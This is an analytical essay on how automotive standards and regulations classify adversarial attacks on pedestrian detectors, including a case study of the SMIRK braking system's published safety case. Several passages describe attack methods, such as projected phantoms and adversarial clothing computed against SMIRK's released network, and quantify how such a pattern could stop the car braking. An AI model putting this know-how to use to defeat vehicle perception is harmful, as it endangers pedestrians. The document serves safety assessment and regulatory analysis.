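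The attacker may also want something other than a collision with a pedestrian. According to *Phantom Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, from Americans for Ben-Gurion University, the researchers who ran the phantom tests mentioned extortion, terrorism and mischief as possible motives. Making cars brake could serve all three. Nobody has to wear anything, the phantom may need to appear only briefly, and the equipment costs a few hundred dollars. A sudden stop on a fast road can cause a rear-end collision, which a cone on the bonnet of a car waiting at a junction is unlikely to do. The objection still partly holds, because a projector is also simpler than an optimised pattern. If the reasoning of Gilmer and colleagues is right, manufacturers should expect phantoms before adversarial jackets.

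The objection also depends on someone intending harm and comparing ways to cause it, so it does not apply to people who wear such patterns only to avoid surveillance cameras.

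## Where standards and law place an attack on perception

Automotive standards sort risks by cause, which makes it hard to classify someone who wears an adversarial pattern only to avoid surveillance cameras. The wording of ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), determines whether the carmaker must account for that person in its safety work. If ISO 21448 excludes the pattern, ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard, may still cover it.

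### The wording of ISO 21448

The current edition, published in June 2022, applies to functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to assess the car's surroundings. ISO specifically mentions emergency intervention systems and driving automation from level 1, where the car assists with steering or speed, to level 5, where it drives itself everywhere. The standard therefore covers a pedestrian detector that triggers an automatic brake.

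The scope includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver looking at a phone because the car seems to be driving well on its own. It excludes cybersecurity threats and feature abuse, the standard's term for "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use". Climbing into the back seat while an assistance system steers would probably count as feature abuse.

The first version, a preliminary document that ISO published in January 2019 and withdrew in June 2022, was worded differently. It stated that "intentional alteration to the system operation is considered feature abuse" and left feature abuse out of scope (ISO, 2019). Its scope did not mention cybersecurity.

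Under the 2019 wording, an engineer had to decide whether someone had intentionally altered how the system operates. A person who wears a computed pattern so that a car will not brake arguably does this without touching the car. But the phrase could also be read to cover only tampering with the vehicle, such as disconnecting a sensor.

The 2022 definition of feature abuse depends on the system's intended use, which it seems only a user, such as a driver or passenger, could violate. A pedestrian does not use the car and may not know that it has automatic braking. The same applies to reasonably foreseeable misuse, so neither term fits a person on a crossing very well. If the 2022 edition excludes the adversarial jacket, it does so almost entirely through the words "cybersecurity threats".

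The jacket falls within SOTIF if "cybersecurity threat" means only a threat to the vehicle's electronics, software or data, such as false messages on its internal network. It falls outside SOTIF if the term covers any deliberate attempt to make the vehicle's systems misbehave. ISO does not specify in the published scope which meaning it intended.

### Three people at a crossing

Suppose three people cross in front of the same car on different evenings, and its detector misses each of them over the same stretch of road. The first is a runner in a reflective jacket. The second is a protester who bought a patterned shirt to stay anonymous on police cameras. The third is an attacker who has computed a pattern for this model of car and wants to cause a crash.

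The runner in the reflective jacket is clearly in scope for the same reasons as the reflective strips in the IIHS tests, and wearing the jacket is not deliberate in the sense used in the exclusions.

ISO's published wording does not settle how to classify a protester wearing a shirt designed to defeat a person detector. An engineer who classifies by the object might call the shirt an attack tool and exclude it. An engineer who classifies by the wearer's intent would treat it as unusual clothing, because the protester does not mean to interfere with the car and would be horrified to learn that it could not detect them. The second view seems stronger, because it is strange to call something a threat when no one is threatening anyone.

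The exclusion covers the attacker on the broad reading. Most engineers would probably adopt this reading, because ISO presumably had people who mean harm in mind when it wrote the exclusion. On the narrow reading, the exclusion does not cover the attacker, because the attacker has not interfered with any vehicle component. It would cover an attacker who sent false commands to the brakes on both readings.

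If the protester is in scope but the attacker is excluded, safety engineers would still have to consider adversarial patterns that people can already buy or download, because anyone wearing one might cross a road. They could collect such clothing, test it on their own detector at braking distance and treat a failure like one caused by reflective strips. Patterns computed for this particular car would remain a matter for the security team. This division also suits the evidence on transfer between networks, since a shirt made for another detector often works poorly and may well make little difference to the safety engineers' own.

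The division between security and SOTIF is not perfectly stable. Once an attacker posts online a pattern designed for a particular car, other people may wear it as a joke or for its looks. The pattern then changes from a security problem to a SOTIF problem, even though the car is the same.

### Rarity and the SOTIF screen

A manufacturer might hope to exclude the protester because hardly anyone wears such shirts. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 differ in how early the manufacturer can take that rarity into account.

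A HARA under ISO 26262 rates each hazardous event on three scales: severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries); exposure, from E1 (a very rare situation) to E4 (a common one); and controllability, from C0 to C3, where C3 means people can hardly prevent the harm. Together, the ratings determine the ASIL, the integrity level that sets how strict the safety work must be. Low-risk combinations receive no ASIL. Engineers label them QM, for quality management, which means the maker's ordinary quality procedures are enough.

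A failure to brake that could kill the pedestrian and that nobody can correct is rated S3 for severity and C3 for controllability. If the analyst describes the situation as "a pedestrian crosses the road in town", exposure is E4 and the result is ASIL D, the highest level. Describing it as "a pedestrian crosses in an adversarial shirt" lowers exposure to E1 and the result to ASIL A, the lowest. ISO 26262 warns against describing situations in so much detail that the rating drops inappropriately, and the second description would be an example.

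The initial SOTIF screen leaves out exposure. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm explain in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) that a hazard needs further evaluation if its severity and controllability ratings are both above zero. Their example is a hands-off driving function that might wrongly classify the road as suitable and invite the driver to let go of the wheel. Their HARA rated this hazard QM, on the grounds that the driver remains responsible for the car. Their SOTIF analysis rated it S2 and C2, which means that injuries could be life-threatening and that most drivers could normally prevent them. The SOTIF analysis therefore required an assessment of the remaining risk.

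A missed pedestrian clearly passes this screen, whatever the person is wearing. Rarity matters only at the next step, when engineers compare the remaining risk with an acceptance criterion. Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles for setting this criterion. One requires a new system to be at least as good as the one it replaces. Another, positive risk balance, requires the safety benefits to outweigh any new risks.

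The choice of principle matters for the protester. Suppose that automatic braking prevents 1,000 serious injuries a year and that its weakness to patterned clothing causes one. The balance is strongly positive, so the manufacturer could accept the weakness. That argument is legitimate, but the safety case has to include it, along with an estimate of how many people wear such clothes and evidence of how well the car detects them. An engineer who rules the shirt out of scope does not have to provide the estimate or the evidence. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) takes a middle course. It describes a method for building safety arguments about AI, applies it to a driverless train, and splits robustness into resistance to attacks and resistance to natural variation such as sensor noise. In the train example, the risk analysis rated the likelihood that someone would craft adversarial examples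 as negligible, so the safety argument treats robustness to attacks as not relevant. A team with expertise in safety, AI and the application has to approve that reasoning.

This is more open than an unstated exclusion, because a reader can challenge the estimate. However, the list of required expertise does not include security, even though the estimate concerns what attackers are likely to do. The estimate would also be harder to defend for a car on a public street than for a train, because far more people can get in front of a car.

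### A second edition in preparation

ISO has begun to revise the standard and could use the revision to settle the question. The latest recorded step for the second edition is stage 20.20, dated 3 July 2026, when experts began to study a working draft. ISO gives this draft the same scope as the 2022 edition, which excludes cybersecurity threats and feature abuse.

The identical wording is weak evidence that ISO plans to keep the exclusions, because a register entry this early in the process may simply carry over the old text. The draft still has to pass through committee, a vote among national standards bodies and final approval, and any of these steps could change the scope. One sentence stating whether "cybersecurity threats" includes objects in the street would settle whether the standard covers attacks that use them.

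### ISO/PAS 8800 and the robustness of AI elements

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI systems. It focuses mainly on machine learning but does not detail specific methods such as deep neural networks. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, the same preliminary form as the 2019 SOTIF document, and has already scheduled it for revision. It covers undesired vehicle behaviour caused by output insufficiencies (such as a missed pedestrian), systematic errors and random hardware errors in the vehicle's AI elements.

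ISO/PAS 8800 describes how to argue that an AI system is robust but sets no threshold for the system to meet. ISO (2024) explains that AI has too many applications and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on products or processes. The document instead sets out how to derive safety requirements for an AI system, choose and check the data, test the trained network, analyse its insufficiencies and monitor it on the road. It also describes safety-related properties that can support a safety argument, and refers to a separate ISO technical report on assessing the robustness of neural networks. The general ISO vocabulary for AI defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". Taken literally, this would include an attack, but no engineer can show that a detector works under any circumstances, so engineers have to specify in the safety argument which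 circumstances matter.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard and risk analysis, which its introduction assigns to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and more specialised standards. The procedure in *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) likewise starts only after engineers have analysed the whole system and set requirements for it. If their analysis left out patterned clothing, the team that trains the detector would receive no requirement about it and could follow every clause of ISO/PAS 8800 without testing a patterned shirt.

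ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, such as error rates. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving (2025)* argues that the existing standards do not achieve this for level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. Setting these targets for adversarial patterns is even harder, because it would start from the frequency of attacks, which nobody knows.

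The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 barely mentions security. Its table of related publications lists three documents on automotive safety and two on AI in general, but not ISO/SAE 21434. ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 21448, which excludes cybersecurity threats, so a reader would naturally assume that the same exclusion applies. Robustness to a printed pattern would then count as a safety property of the network only if the safety analysis already included the pattern for some other reason.

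Even a manufacturer that has tested for adversarial patterns can't rely on the result indefinitely. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that fine-tuning a network changes its weights and makes earlier validation obsolete. So even if a supplier shows that a general-purpose backbone resists a set of shirts, the carmaker has to repeat the test after adapting the backbone to its own cameras and after later updates.

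### Does an object in the street fit ISO/SAE 21434?

If ISO 21448 does not cover the attacker, the obvious standard to apply to the adversarial pattern is ISO/SAE 21434, which ISO and the engineering association SAE published in 2021. It sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including their components and interfaces, from concept to decommissioning.

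The camera is a component and light is its input, although the jacket is not a component and has no cable or radio link to one. Several of the standard's basic terms also fit the attack. A damage scenario is a harmful consequence that involves the vehicle and affects a road user, such as a pedestrian. An attack path is a set of deliberate actions that realizes a threat, which could include printing a pattern and wearing it at a crossing.

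The standard defines a threat scenario as a potential cause of harm to the cybersecurity properties of an asset, typically its confidentiality, integrity or availability. It is difficult to say which of these an attack on perception compromises. The attacker has not read secret data, so confidentiality is intact, and the system is running, so it is available in the ordinary sense. Whether integrity is lost depends on the asset. The camera image keeps its integrity because it is an accurate record of the street, but the attacker has made the detector's list of objects wrong, and an analyst can reasonably describe this as a loss of integrity.

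An attack on perception can fit ISO/SAE 21434, but only if the analyst chooses the detector's output as an asset. An analyst who lists only hardware, software, keys and network messages will not identify the jacket as a threat. The TARA would also have to rate how feasible the attack is, and the Karlsruhe researchers have proposed a way to do this. The standard leaves the choice of technical measures to the manufacturer, so retraining a detector is as acceptable as encryption.

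The protester fits much less well, because no one is deliberately trying to cause a crash. A security analyst could cite such shirts as evidence of how easily an attacker could obtain one, but the protester is not carrying out an attack by crossing the road. The two standards treat the three people as follows.

| Person at the crossing | ISO 21448 (SOTIF) | ISO/SAE 21434 (cybersecurity) |
|---|---|---|
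| Runner in a reflective jacket | In | Out |
| Protester in an anti-surveillance shirt | Undecided, with the better argument for in | Probably out |
| Attacker in a computed pattern | Out on the broad reading, in on the narrow one | In if the detector's output is an asset |

The attacker and the protester can each end up outside the scope of both standards. This happens to the attacker only if safety engineers interpret the exclusion of "cybersecurity threats" broadly and security engineers list their assets narrowly. It happens to the protester whenever safety engineers classify the shirt as an attack tool. SMIRK, a published safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, relied on the exclusion to leave attacks out.

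### UL 4600

UL 4600, which the US standards organisation UL first published in 2020, starts from the safety case. It is a standard for evaluating autonomous products that operate without human supervision, so its main subject includes robotaxis but not cars whose only automatic function is emergency braking.

Like ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 sets no pass mark for detecting pedestrians. It is largely a list of topics for a safety case to address. Some are mandatory, and the developer may omit others if it records the reason, which an independent assessor can examine. The topics include perception and machine learning, so the developer has to argue that its training data are adequate and that its learned components are robust enough for the vehicle's operating environment. UL 4600 also requires a cybersecurity plan but leaves the technical detail of security work to other standards.

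A UL 4600 safety case can include an adversarial weakness as evidence about the detector's robustness or as a threat in the security plan to which the safety case refers. The advantage over ISO 21448 is that one argument covers the whole vehicle. An assessor who finds adversarial patterns in neither place can ask why, and the developer cannot answer simply by citing the scope of a standard. However, this depends on the assessor knowing that such patterns exist. A developer can still satisfy a less informed assessor with a paragraph that calls attacks unlikely.

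These standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. Carmakers follow them partly because courts and authorities may treat them as the state of the art, but permission to sell a vehicle depends on the law.

### UN Regulation 155

In February 2021, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) warned that attackers could manipulate image recognition so that a self-driving car fails to recognise people on a crossing. In their joint report, *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, they treated this as a cybersecurity problem and recommended that the industry regularly assess the security of AI components throughout their life.

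UN Regulation 155, which covers vehicle cybersecurity, entered into force in January 2021. In countries that apply it, a manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cyber risk before it can obtain type approval, the official permission to sell a model. The EU has required this for all new cars since July 2024.

The regulation's definition of cybersecurity favours a narrow reading. It refers to protecting vehicles and their functions from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a jacket printed with an adversarial pattern hardly threatens the camera as a component. The annex lists many threats that manufacturers must consider, mostly involving servers, communication channels, software updates and physical access to the car's electronics. One entry mentions interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, but it belongs to a group about connectivity, and its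 drafters probably had radio signals in mind more than patterned clothing.

Regulation 155 also requires the manufacturer to consider any relevant risk outside its list of threats when it assesses a vehicle type. After the ENISA and JRC report and several years of published attacks, a carmaker would struggle to argue that it could not have known about adversarial patterns. The regulation therefore gives an approval authority a basis for asking about them, but does not guarantee that the authority will ask.

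### The UN rules on automated driving

The rules for driverless systems that the UN forum approved on 24 June 2026 start from the vehicle's behaviour. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the draft's central principle is that the system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Such a driver would see a woman in a garish jacket and brake. By that comparison alone, a car that hits her has fallen short, whether she is the runner, the protester or the attacker's unwitting victim.

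The manufacturer could argue that the risk is not unreasonable because jackets with adversarial patterns are rare. The authority would then have to judge that claim using the safety case, which the manufacturer must submit with evidence that its simulations and road tests are credible. Officials do not need to decide whether a pattern is a cyber threat before asking for evidence that the car will brake.

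The rules were not yet in force in the autumn of 2026. According to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, countries approved identical rules in two votes because two separate treaties govern vehicle regulations. Under the 1958 treaty, which has 62 parties, members recognise each other's approvals. The UN notified them of the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185, on 30 July 2026. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months (United Nations, 2026). Blocking it would take 13 objections by the end of January 2027. More than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour, so that many objections seem unlikely.

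The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 treaty, which does not provide for mutual recognition. In these countries, the rules take effect only as far as each country adopts them. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency NHTSA, says that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and must notify the forum if it cannot. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) includes remarks by China's representative, who described a national regulation that is based on the draft but adds more detailed provisions.

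The new rules do not cover assisted driving. A car whose driver is in charge and whose automatic brake is only a backup needs no safety case under Regulation 185, even if it has the same detector as a robotaxi.

Experts were already discussing how to apply and amend the rules in October 2026. A British paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs identified some requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision. Such a gap would matter for adversarial patterns, because a general duty to drive as well as a careful human is of little use if inspectors have no instructions for checking whether a vehicle meets it when pedestrians wear unusual clothing.

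A Dutch proposal from the same month would add an AI management system to the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring in service, and would rely on organisational processes rather than technical test procedures for AI. This could make responsibility for adversarial patterns clearer, since the people who control the training data would have a regulatory duty. It could also let the safety and cybersecurity departments pass the problem to a third department.

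In its paper, Japan also raised the concern that the root cause of an accident is difficult to find with end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from camera image to driving decision. Such a system may have no separate list of detected people that an analyst could examine or declare an asset. An investigator could find that the car failed to brake but be unable to establish that the jacket was the reason.

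### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the clearest of these laws on adversarial examples. Article 15 sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their environment, including those that arise from interaction with people, which would cover the runner. The attacker would fall under a further requirement that the systems resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the technical measures must address inputs designed to make a model err, and the Act explicitly names adversarial examples.

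The protester is again hard to classify, because the shirt is an input designed to make a model err, but the protester is not trying to alter the car's output. The same article requires both resistance to attack and robustness to people in the environment, so the manufacturer would have to deal with the shirt under one requirement or the other.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not directly bind carmakers for the systems in type-approved vehicles. The Act exempts products covered by certain older EU laws, including the vehicle type-approval laws, from most of its obligations. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts further rules under those laws. A type-approval authority therefore can't refuse a car simply because its pedestrian detector fails Article 15. The requirement applies to manufacturers only once the Commission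 has written it into a vehicle rule, and "take into account" leaves the Commission considerable freedom over how to do that.

### The US rule on pedestrian braking

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards instead of obtaining type approval, and NHTSA can test the vehicles afterwards and order recalls. In 2024 the agency issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking that responds to pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The standard set September 2029 as the general compliance date.

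The standard specifies performance tests with dummies in ordinary clothing. It requires neither a safety case nor tests with computed patterns. Like the IIHS rating of the Honda CR-V, a pass therefore gives a safety engineer little information about any of the three people at the crossing.

NHTSA has published only voluntary guidance on cybersecurity. Unlike Regulation 155, the 2022 edition of this guidance explicitly mentions attacks through the scene. It advises manufacturers to consider manipulated sensor inputs, such as altered road signs, blinded cameras and false detections deliberately induced in a machine-learning system.

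The agency was also planning new voluntary guidance on automated driving. Its list of possible chapters, as reported by GlobalAutoRegs, includes the safety case, testing methods and monitoring after deployment, but has no separate chapter on cybersecurity. The consultation is due to run until the end of July 2027.

The boundary between safety and security matters less in US recall law, which requires a manufacturer to recall a vehicle with a safety defect regardless of which engineering department should have prevented it. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles over a weakness that only an attacker could exploit, after researchers took control of a Jeep through its internet connection. A pattern that reliably hid pedestrians from one popular vehicle model could also lead to a recall. But a recall happens only after someone has found the defect, and it does not establish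 what the manufacturer should test before sale.

### Who has to act when each standard points to the other

In countries that apply both UN regulations, the manufacturer of a driverless car will need approval for its cybersecurity under Regulation 155 and for its driving system under Regulation 185. The manufacturer can divide the work between departments, but if an authority asks about the pattern in one procedure, the manufacturer cannot answer by citing a file that does not cover it. For a car with ordinary driver assistance, Regulation 155 still applies but Regulation 185 does not, so the cybersecurity assessment may be the only point at which an authority could ask about the attacker's pattern. Regulation 155 gives the authority little reason to ask about the protester's shirt.

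The company that trains the detector is often not the company that sells the car. In October 2026 British officials presented UN experts with a paper on approving a driving system separately from the vehicle. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, their concerns include requirements that are hard to split, suppliers that withhold information and unclear legal responsibility. A carmaker that buys a detector should therefore state in the contract whether the supplier must test it against adversarial clothing and whether the supplier will share the results. Without the network or its training data, the carmaker can run black-box tests but cannot retrain the detector itself.

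ISO 26262 already requires a manufacturer's functional safety and cybersecurity teams to communicate. For the attacker's pattern, the security team can best watch for new attacks and judge who might use them, but only the perception team can test the detector at braking distance and improve it. The manager who releases the vehicle has to check that one of the two files contains the test result. The protester's shirt involves no attacker for the security team to assess, so the safety engineers are responsible for it.

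## SMIRK: a published safety case that leaves attacks out

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers stress that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for its machine-learning component, together with the code, the trained network, the images and the test records. The safety case does not cover attacks. The team came from the Swedish research institute RISE, Lund University and four engineering companies. Researchers had previously lacked an open system for studying how to build a safety case of this kind.

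### From radar echo to full braking

SMIRK uses a radar and a single front camera that records images of 752 by 480 pixels. It brakes only if every check in this sequence succeeds.

1. The radar detects an object, and the software calculates the time to collision from the object's relative speed.
2. If this time is under 4 seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector, a small version of YOLOv5. The detector reports a pedestrian if a box scores above 0.448.
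3. A monitor checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images.
4. A set of rules checks whether the detection is physically plausible. Pedestrians do not fly, for example.
5. SMIRK applies the brakes at full power.

The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image, here by about 97%, and then rebuilds it. Because it learned from the training images, it rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, the monitor rejects the detection as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. It works only on objects at least 10 metres away. Once it rejects an object, that object stays rejected, whatever later images contain.

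The sequence follows from the team's hazard analysis. A missed pedestrian could die, but the driver can still brake. Needless braking, or "ghost braking", can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. The developers therefore added checks that can prevent braking but none that can start it.

They also kept the operating conditions as simple as possible. SMIRK operates at up to 70 km/h on single-lane country roads, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. The simulator supplied eight human figures: six adults in casual or office clothes, a child and a male construction worker.

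### AMLAS, stage by stage

The safety case follows a University of York method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS divides the argument about a machine-learning component into six stages. Each stage ends in a claim that the developers have to support with evidence.

| Stage | What the developers have to argue | What SMIRK's developers supplied |
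|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet, and in what setting | A braking requirement, a hazard analysis and the operating conditions |
| 2. Requirements | That the requirements for the network are a valid translation of those for the system | Numerical limits, and a formal inspection by the project partners |
| 3. Data | That the images are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Images from 4,928 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with geometric shapes |
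| 4. Learning | That the choice of network and its training suit the requirements | A development log and tests on separate images |
| 5. Verification | That the network meets its requirements on images that played no part in its development | Tests on 208,884 images, led by engineers who had not built the network |
| 6. Deployment | That the requirements still hold once the network is part of the system | Braking tests in the simulator and a log of known errors |

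The method calls for 34 documents, data sets and other items. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues describe it as iterative in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025). If verification reveals conditions in which the network breaks a requirement, developers can revise the robustness requirements and collect more data.

AMLAS would therefore allow for hostile patterns, but it starts from the system's safety requirements. SMIRK's requirements came from a SOTIF process, so anything that process excluded was already missing at stage 1, and no later stage would add it back.

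### Requirements and results

SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The developers split this into two parts. The "if" requires the detector to identify a pedestrian whenever the radar gives a time to collision under 4 seconds. The "only if" requires the system to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. The developers set numerical limits, and the verification team tested the system against them with and without the monitor.

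| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The share found looks low next to the share missed because the team divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. The detector also has to locate a pedestrian to within 50 cm, and its largest error was 12.8 cm. It has to process ten images a second, and its slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds.

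The limit on sequences with more than one miss is 1% in the written requirement but 3% in the results. The detector alone meets both limits, but the complete system, at 2.3%, meets only the 3% limit.

The monitor removed most of the false positives but added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres. Of these, 2,546 were images of the construction worker. The detector alone had missed him in just 54 of about 69,000 images, so the monitor was discarding correct detections. Calculated from the published tables, the complete system's miss rate for him was about 9% in nearby images, above the 7% limit it met on average. The training images contained only two men and a woman in casual or office clothes, so the monitor probably rejected him because of his work clothes. The error log covers children and partly hidden people but not him.

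In the braking tests, SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked for a geometric shape in the 13 scenarios that tested this. Borg and colleagues conclude that they have shown how to provide sufficient evidence that the machine learning in SMIRK is safe within its operating conditions.

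Four robustness requirements have no numerical limit. The detector must perform in every situation within the operating conditions and identify pedestrians whatever their upright pose, size or appearance. The independent evidence on appearance comes from three pedestrian figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and the construction worker.

### What the exclusion gains

Borg and colleagues write that SOTIF "explicitly excludes antagonistic attacks, thus we do not discuss any security concerns". "Antagonistic attacks" is their paraphrase, and it matches the broad reading of the standard. They gave security a low priority among SMIRK's qualities for the same reason.

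Leaving attacks out kept the argument to a manageable size. Even an empty country road with one pedestrian required all 34 items, and Borg and colleagues call the resulting safety case considerable. Excluding attacks also keeps the limits testable, because a 7% miss rate refers to a known set of scenarios that the team generated systematically, and another team can repeat the test and get the same answer. Such an average would be uninformative if an attacker chose the clothing, angle and distance.

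The exclusion also divides the work between safety and security. Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) describe how this might work in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, where they assessed an early design of SMIRK against a European checklist. They imagined a supplier developing SMIRK for a carmaker. The supplier would obtain certification under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard, but the carmaker would lead the main security effort because SMIRK depends on the vehicle's network.

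SMIRK's safety case leaves out adversarial attacks, but Borg and colleagues saw good reasons to consider safety and security together. In 2022, they planned to use SMIRK to study such attacks. There seems to be no published follow-up.

### A patterned jacket on SMIRK's road

Borg and colleagues did not test a hiding pattern, so the following analysis is an inference from their published design and figures.

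Suppose a woman wearing a jacket with a pattern meant to hide her from the detector walks onto SMIRK's country road as a car approaches at 50 km/h. The time to collision falls below 4 seconds when the car is 56 metres away. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the car needs 21 metres to stop. That leaves 35 metres in which to detect her, which the car covers in 2.5 seconds. At ten images a second, the detector processes about 25 images in that time.

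SMIRK's published sequence does not require several detections in a row, so a single detection is enough if the monitor accepts it. Even if the pattern has a 90% chance of hiding the woman in each image, independently of the others, it has only about a 7% chance (0.9²⁵) of hiding her in all 25. That chance would be higher if the misses were clustered.

The monitor makes her position much worse. Let q be the chance that the pattern hides her in one image, n the number of images, and r the chance that the monitor rejects her when the detector first finds her. Because a rejected object stays rejected, the chance that SMIRK does not brake in time is

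qⁿ + (1 − qⁿ)·r.

With q at 0.9, n at 25 and r at 0.5, SMIRK has a 54% chance of failing to brake, mostly because of the monitor. Even if the pattern had no effect on the detector, SMIRK would fail to brake with probability r. Nobody has measured r for a patterned jacket, but the monitor rejected a construction worker in some images, so it could plausibly reject someone in a garish jacket more often.

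The radar detects her body throughout the approach, and in the simulator she would have the same radar signature as every other pedestrian. But a radar detection only makes SMIRK check the camera image. The car brakes only if both sensors detect her, so evading the camera is enough to prevent braking.

The monitor cannot help either, because it examines the contents of the detector's bounding box. If the detector misses the pedestrian, there is no box and the monitor does not run. If the detector finds her, the monitor can only allow or prevent braking. A better attack detector at the same point in the sequence would have the same limitations.

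The camera's low resolution makes an attack harder. According to its specifications, a woman 1.7 metres tall would appear about 27 pixels tall at 56 metres and 74 pixels tall at 21 metres. An A4 sheet on her chest would appear only 5 pixels tall at the longer distance and 13 at the shorter, so the attacker would probably need a full outfit printed with the adversarial pattern. However, the attacker could download the trained network and use full knowledge of it to compute that pattern.

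#### Which requirements and claims fail

If SMIRK does not brake for a pedestrian whose clothes were designed to defeat a detector, it violates its top requirement. If the detector missed her, SMIRK also violates the requirements to identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios and to do so irrespective of their appearance. The appearance requirement has no exception for such clothes. Borg and colleagues excluded attacks from the scope of the safety case but kept a requirement that an attack can violate.

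A developer could reply that a patterned jacket is not among the kinds of clothing listed in the operating conditions. That argument works in a simulator, where nothing appears unless the developers add it. A manufacturer can stop a function from operating at night, but it cannot keep people in unlisted clothes off the road.

SMIRK might still meet its numerical limits. If its miss rate for everyone else stayed at the measured 3.2%, it could miss every person in a patterned jacket and stay within the 7% limit as long as such people appeared in fewer than 3.9% of images. An assessor who looks only at the results table could therefore approve a system that never detects a small group of pedestrians.

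Several claims in the argument lose their support. The images are no longer complete, nor are the verification data sufficient to test what the requirements intend. The claim that the design responds acceptably to erroneous input partly fails because the monitor never examines a person the detector misses. The claims about ghost braking, position and processing speed are unaffected.

A missed requirement does not by itself make the risk unacceptable. SMIRK assists a driver, who can see the woman and brake, and the hazard analysis relies on the driver to do so. If the driver is attentive, the woman is no worse off than in front of a car without SMIRK. A driverless car with the same detector would not have this fallback.

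#### What would restore them

The developers could start by computing patterns against the released network and monitor, together and separately. They could put each pattern on all eight figures and run complete approaches in the simulator. The limit should apply to the share of approaches in which SMIRK brakes too late, not to a share of images. About 300 approaches with one pattern and no failures would show, at the 95% confidence level, that the failure rate for that pattern is below 1%. The result would apply only to that pattern, so the team would have to repeat the search as attacks improve. A system for real roads would also need tests with printed clothes and its own camera.

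Changes to the design could reduce the dependence on such tests. The monitor could examine the part of the image where the radar detects an object, even when the detector finds nobody there, and warn the driver if the contents look unfamiliar. The developers could also drop the rule that one rejection is final, then check how many false detections return. More drastically, they could let the radar alone trigger the brakes at the last moment. This would protect the woman, but the car would also brake for traffic cones and boxes, and the hazard analysis treats such unnecessary braking as a hazard.

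### What counted as robustness at the crossing

Borg and colleagues adapted most of SMIRK's requirements from an earlier safety argument for a self-driving car in Britain. That argument, *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), starts from the rule that the car shall stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. When the car is 50 metres away, its detector must find everyone on the crossing or within a metre of it and locate them to within 50 cm. It may miss a person in at most one image in five.

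Gauerhof and colleagues included two requirements under robustness, neither of which mentions an attacker. The detector has to work in every situation within the operating conditions, such as different weather and different kinds of pedestrian. It also has to cope with defined component failures, such as a scratched lens.

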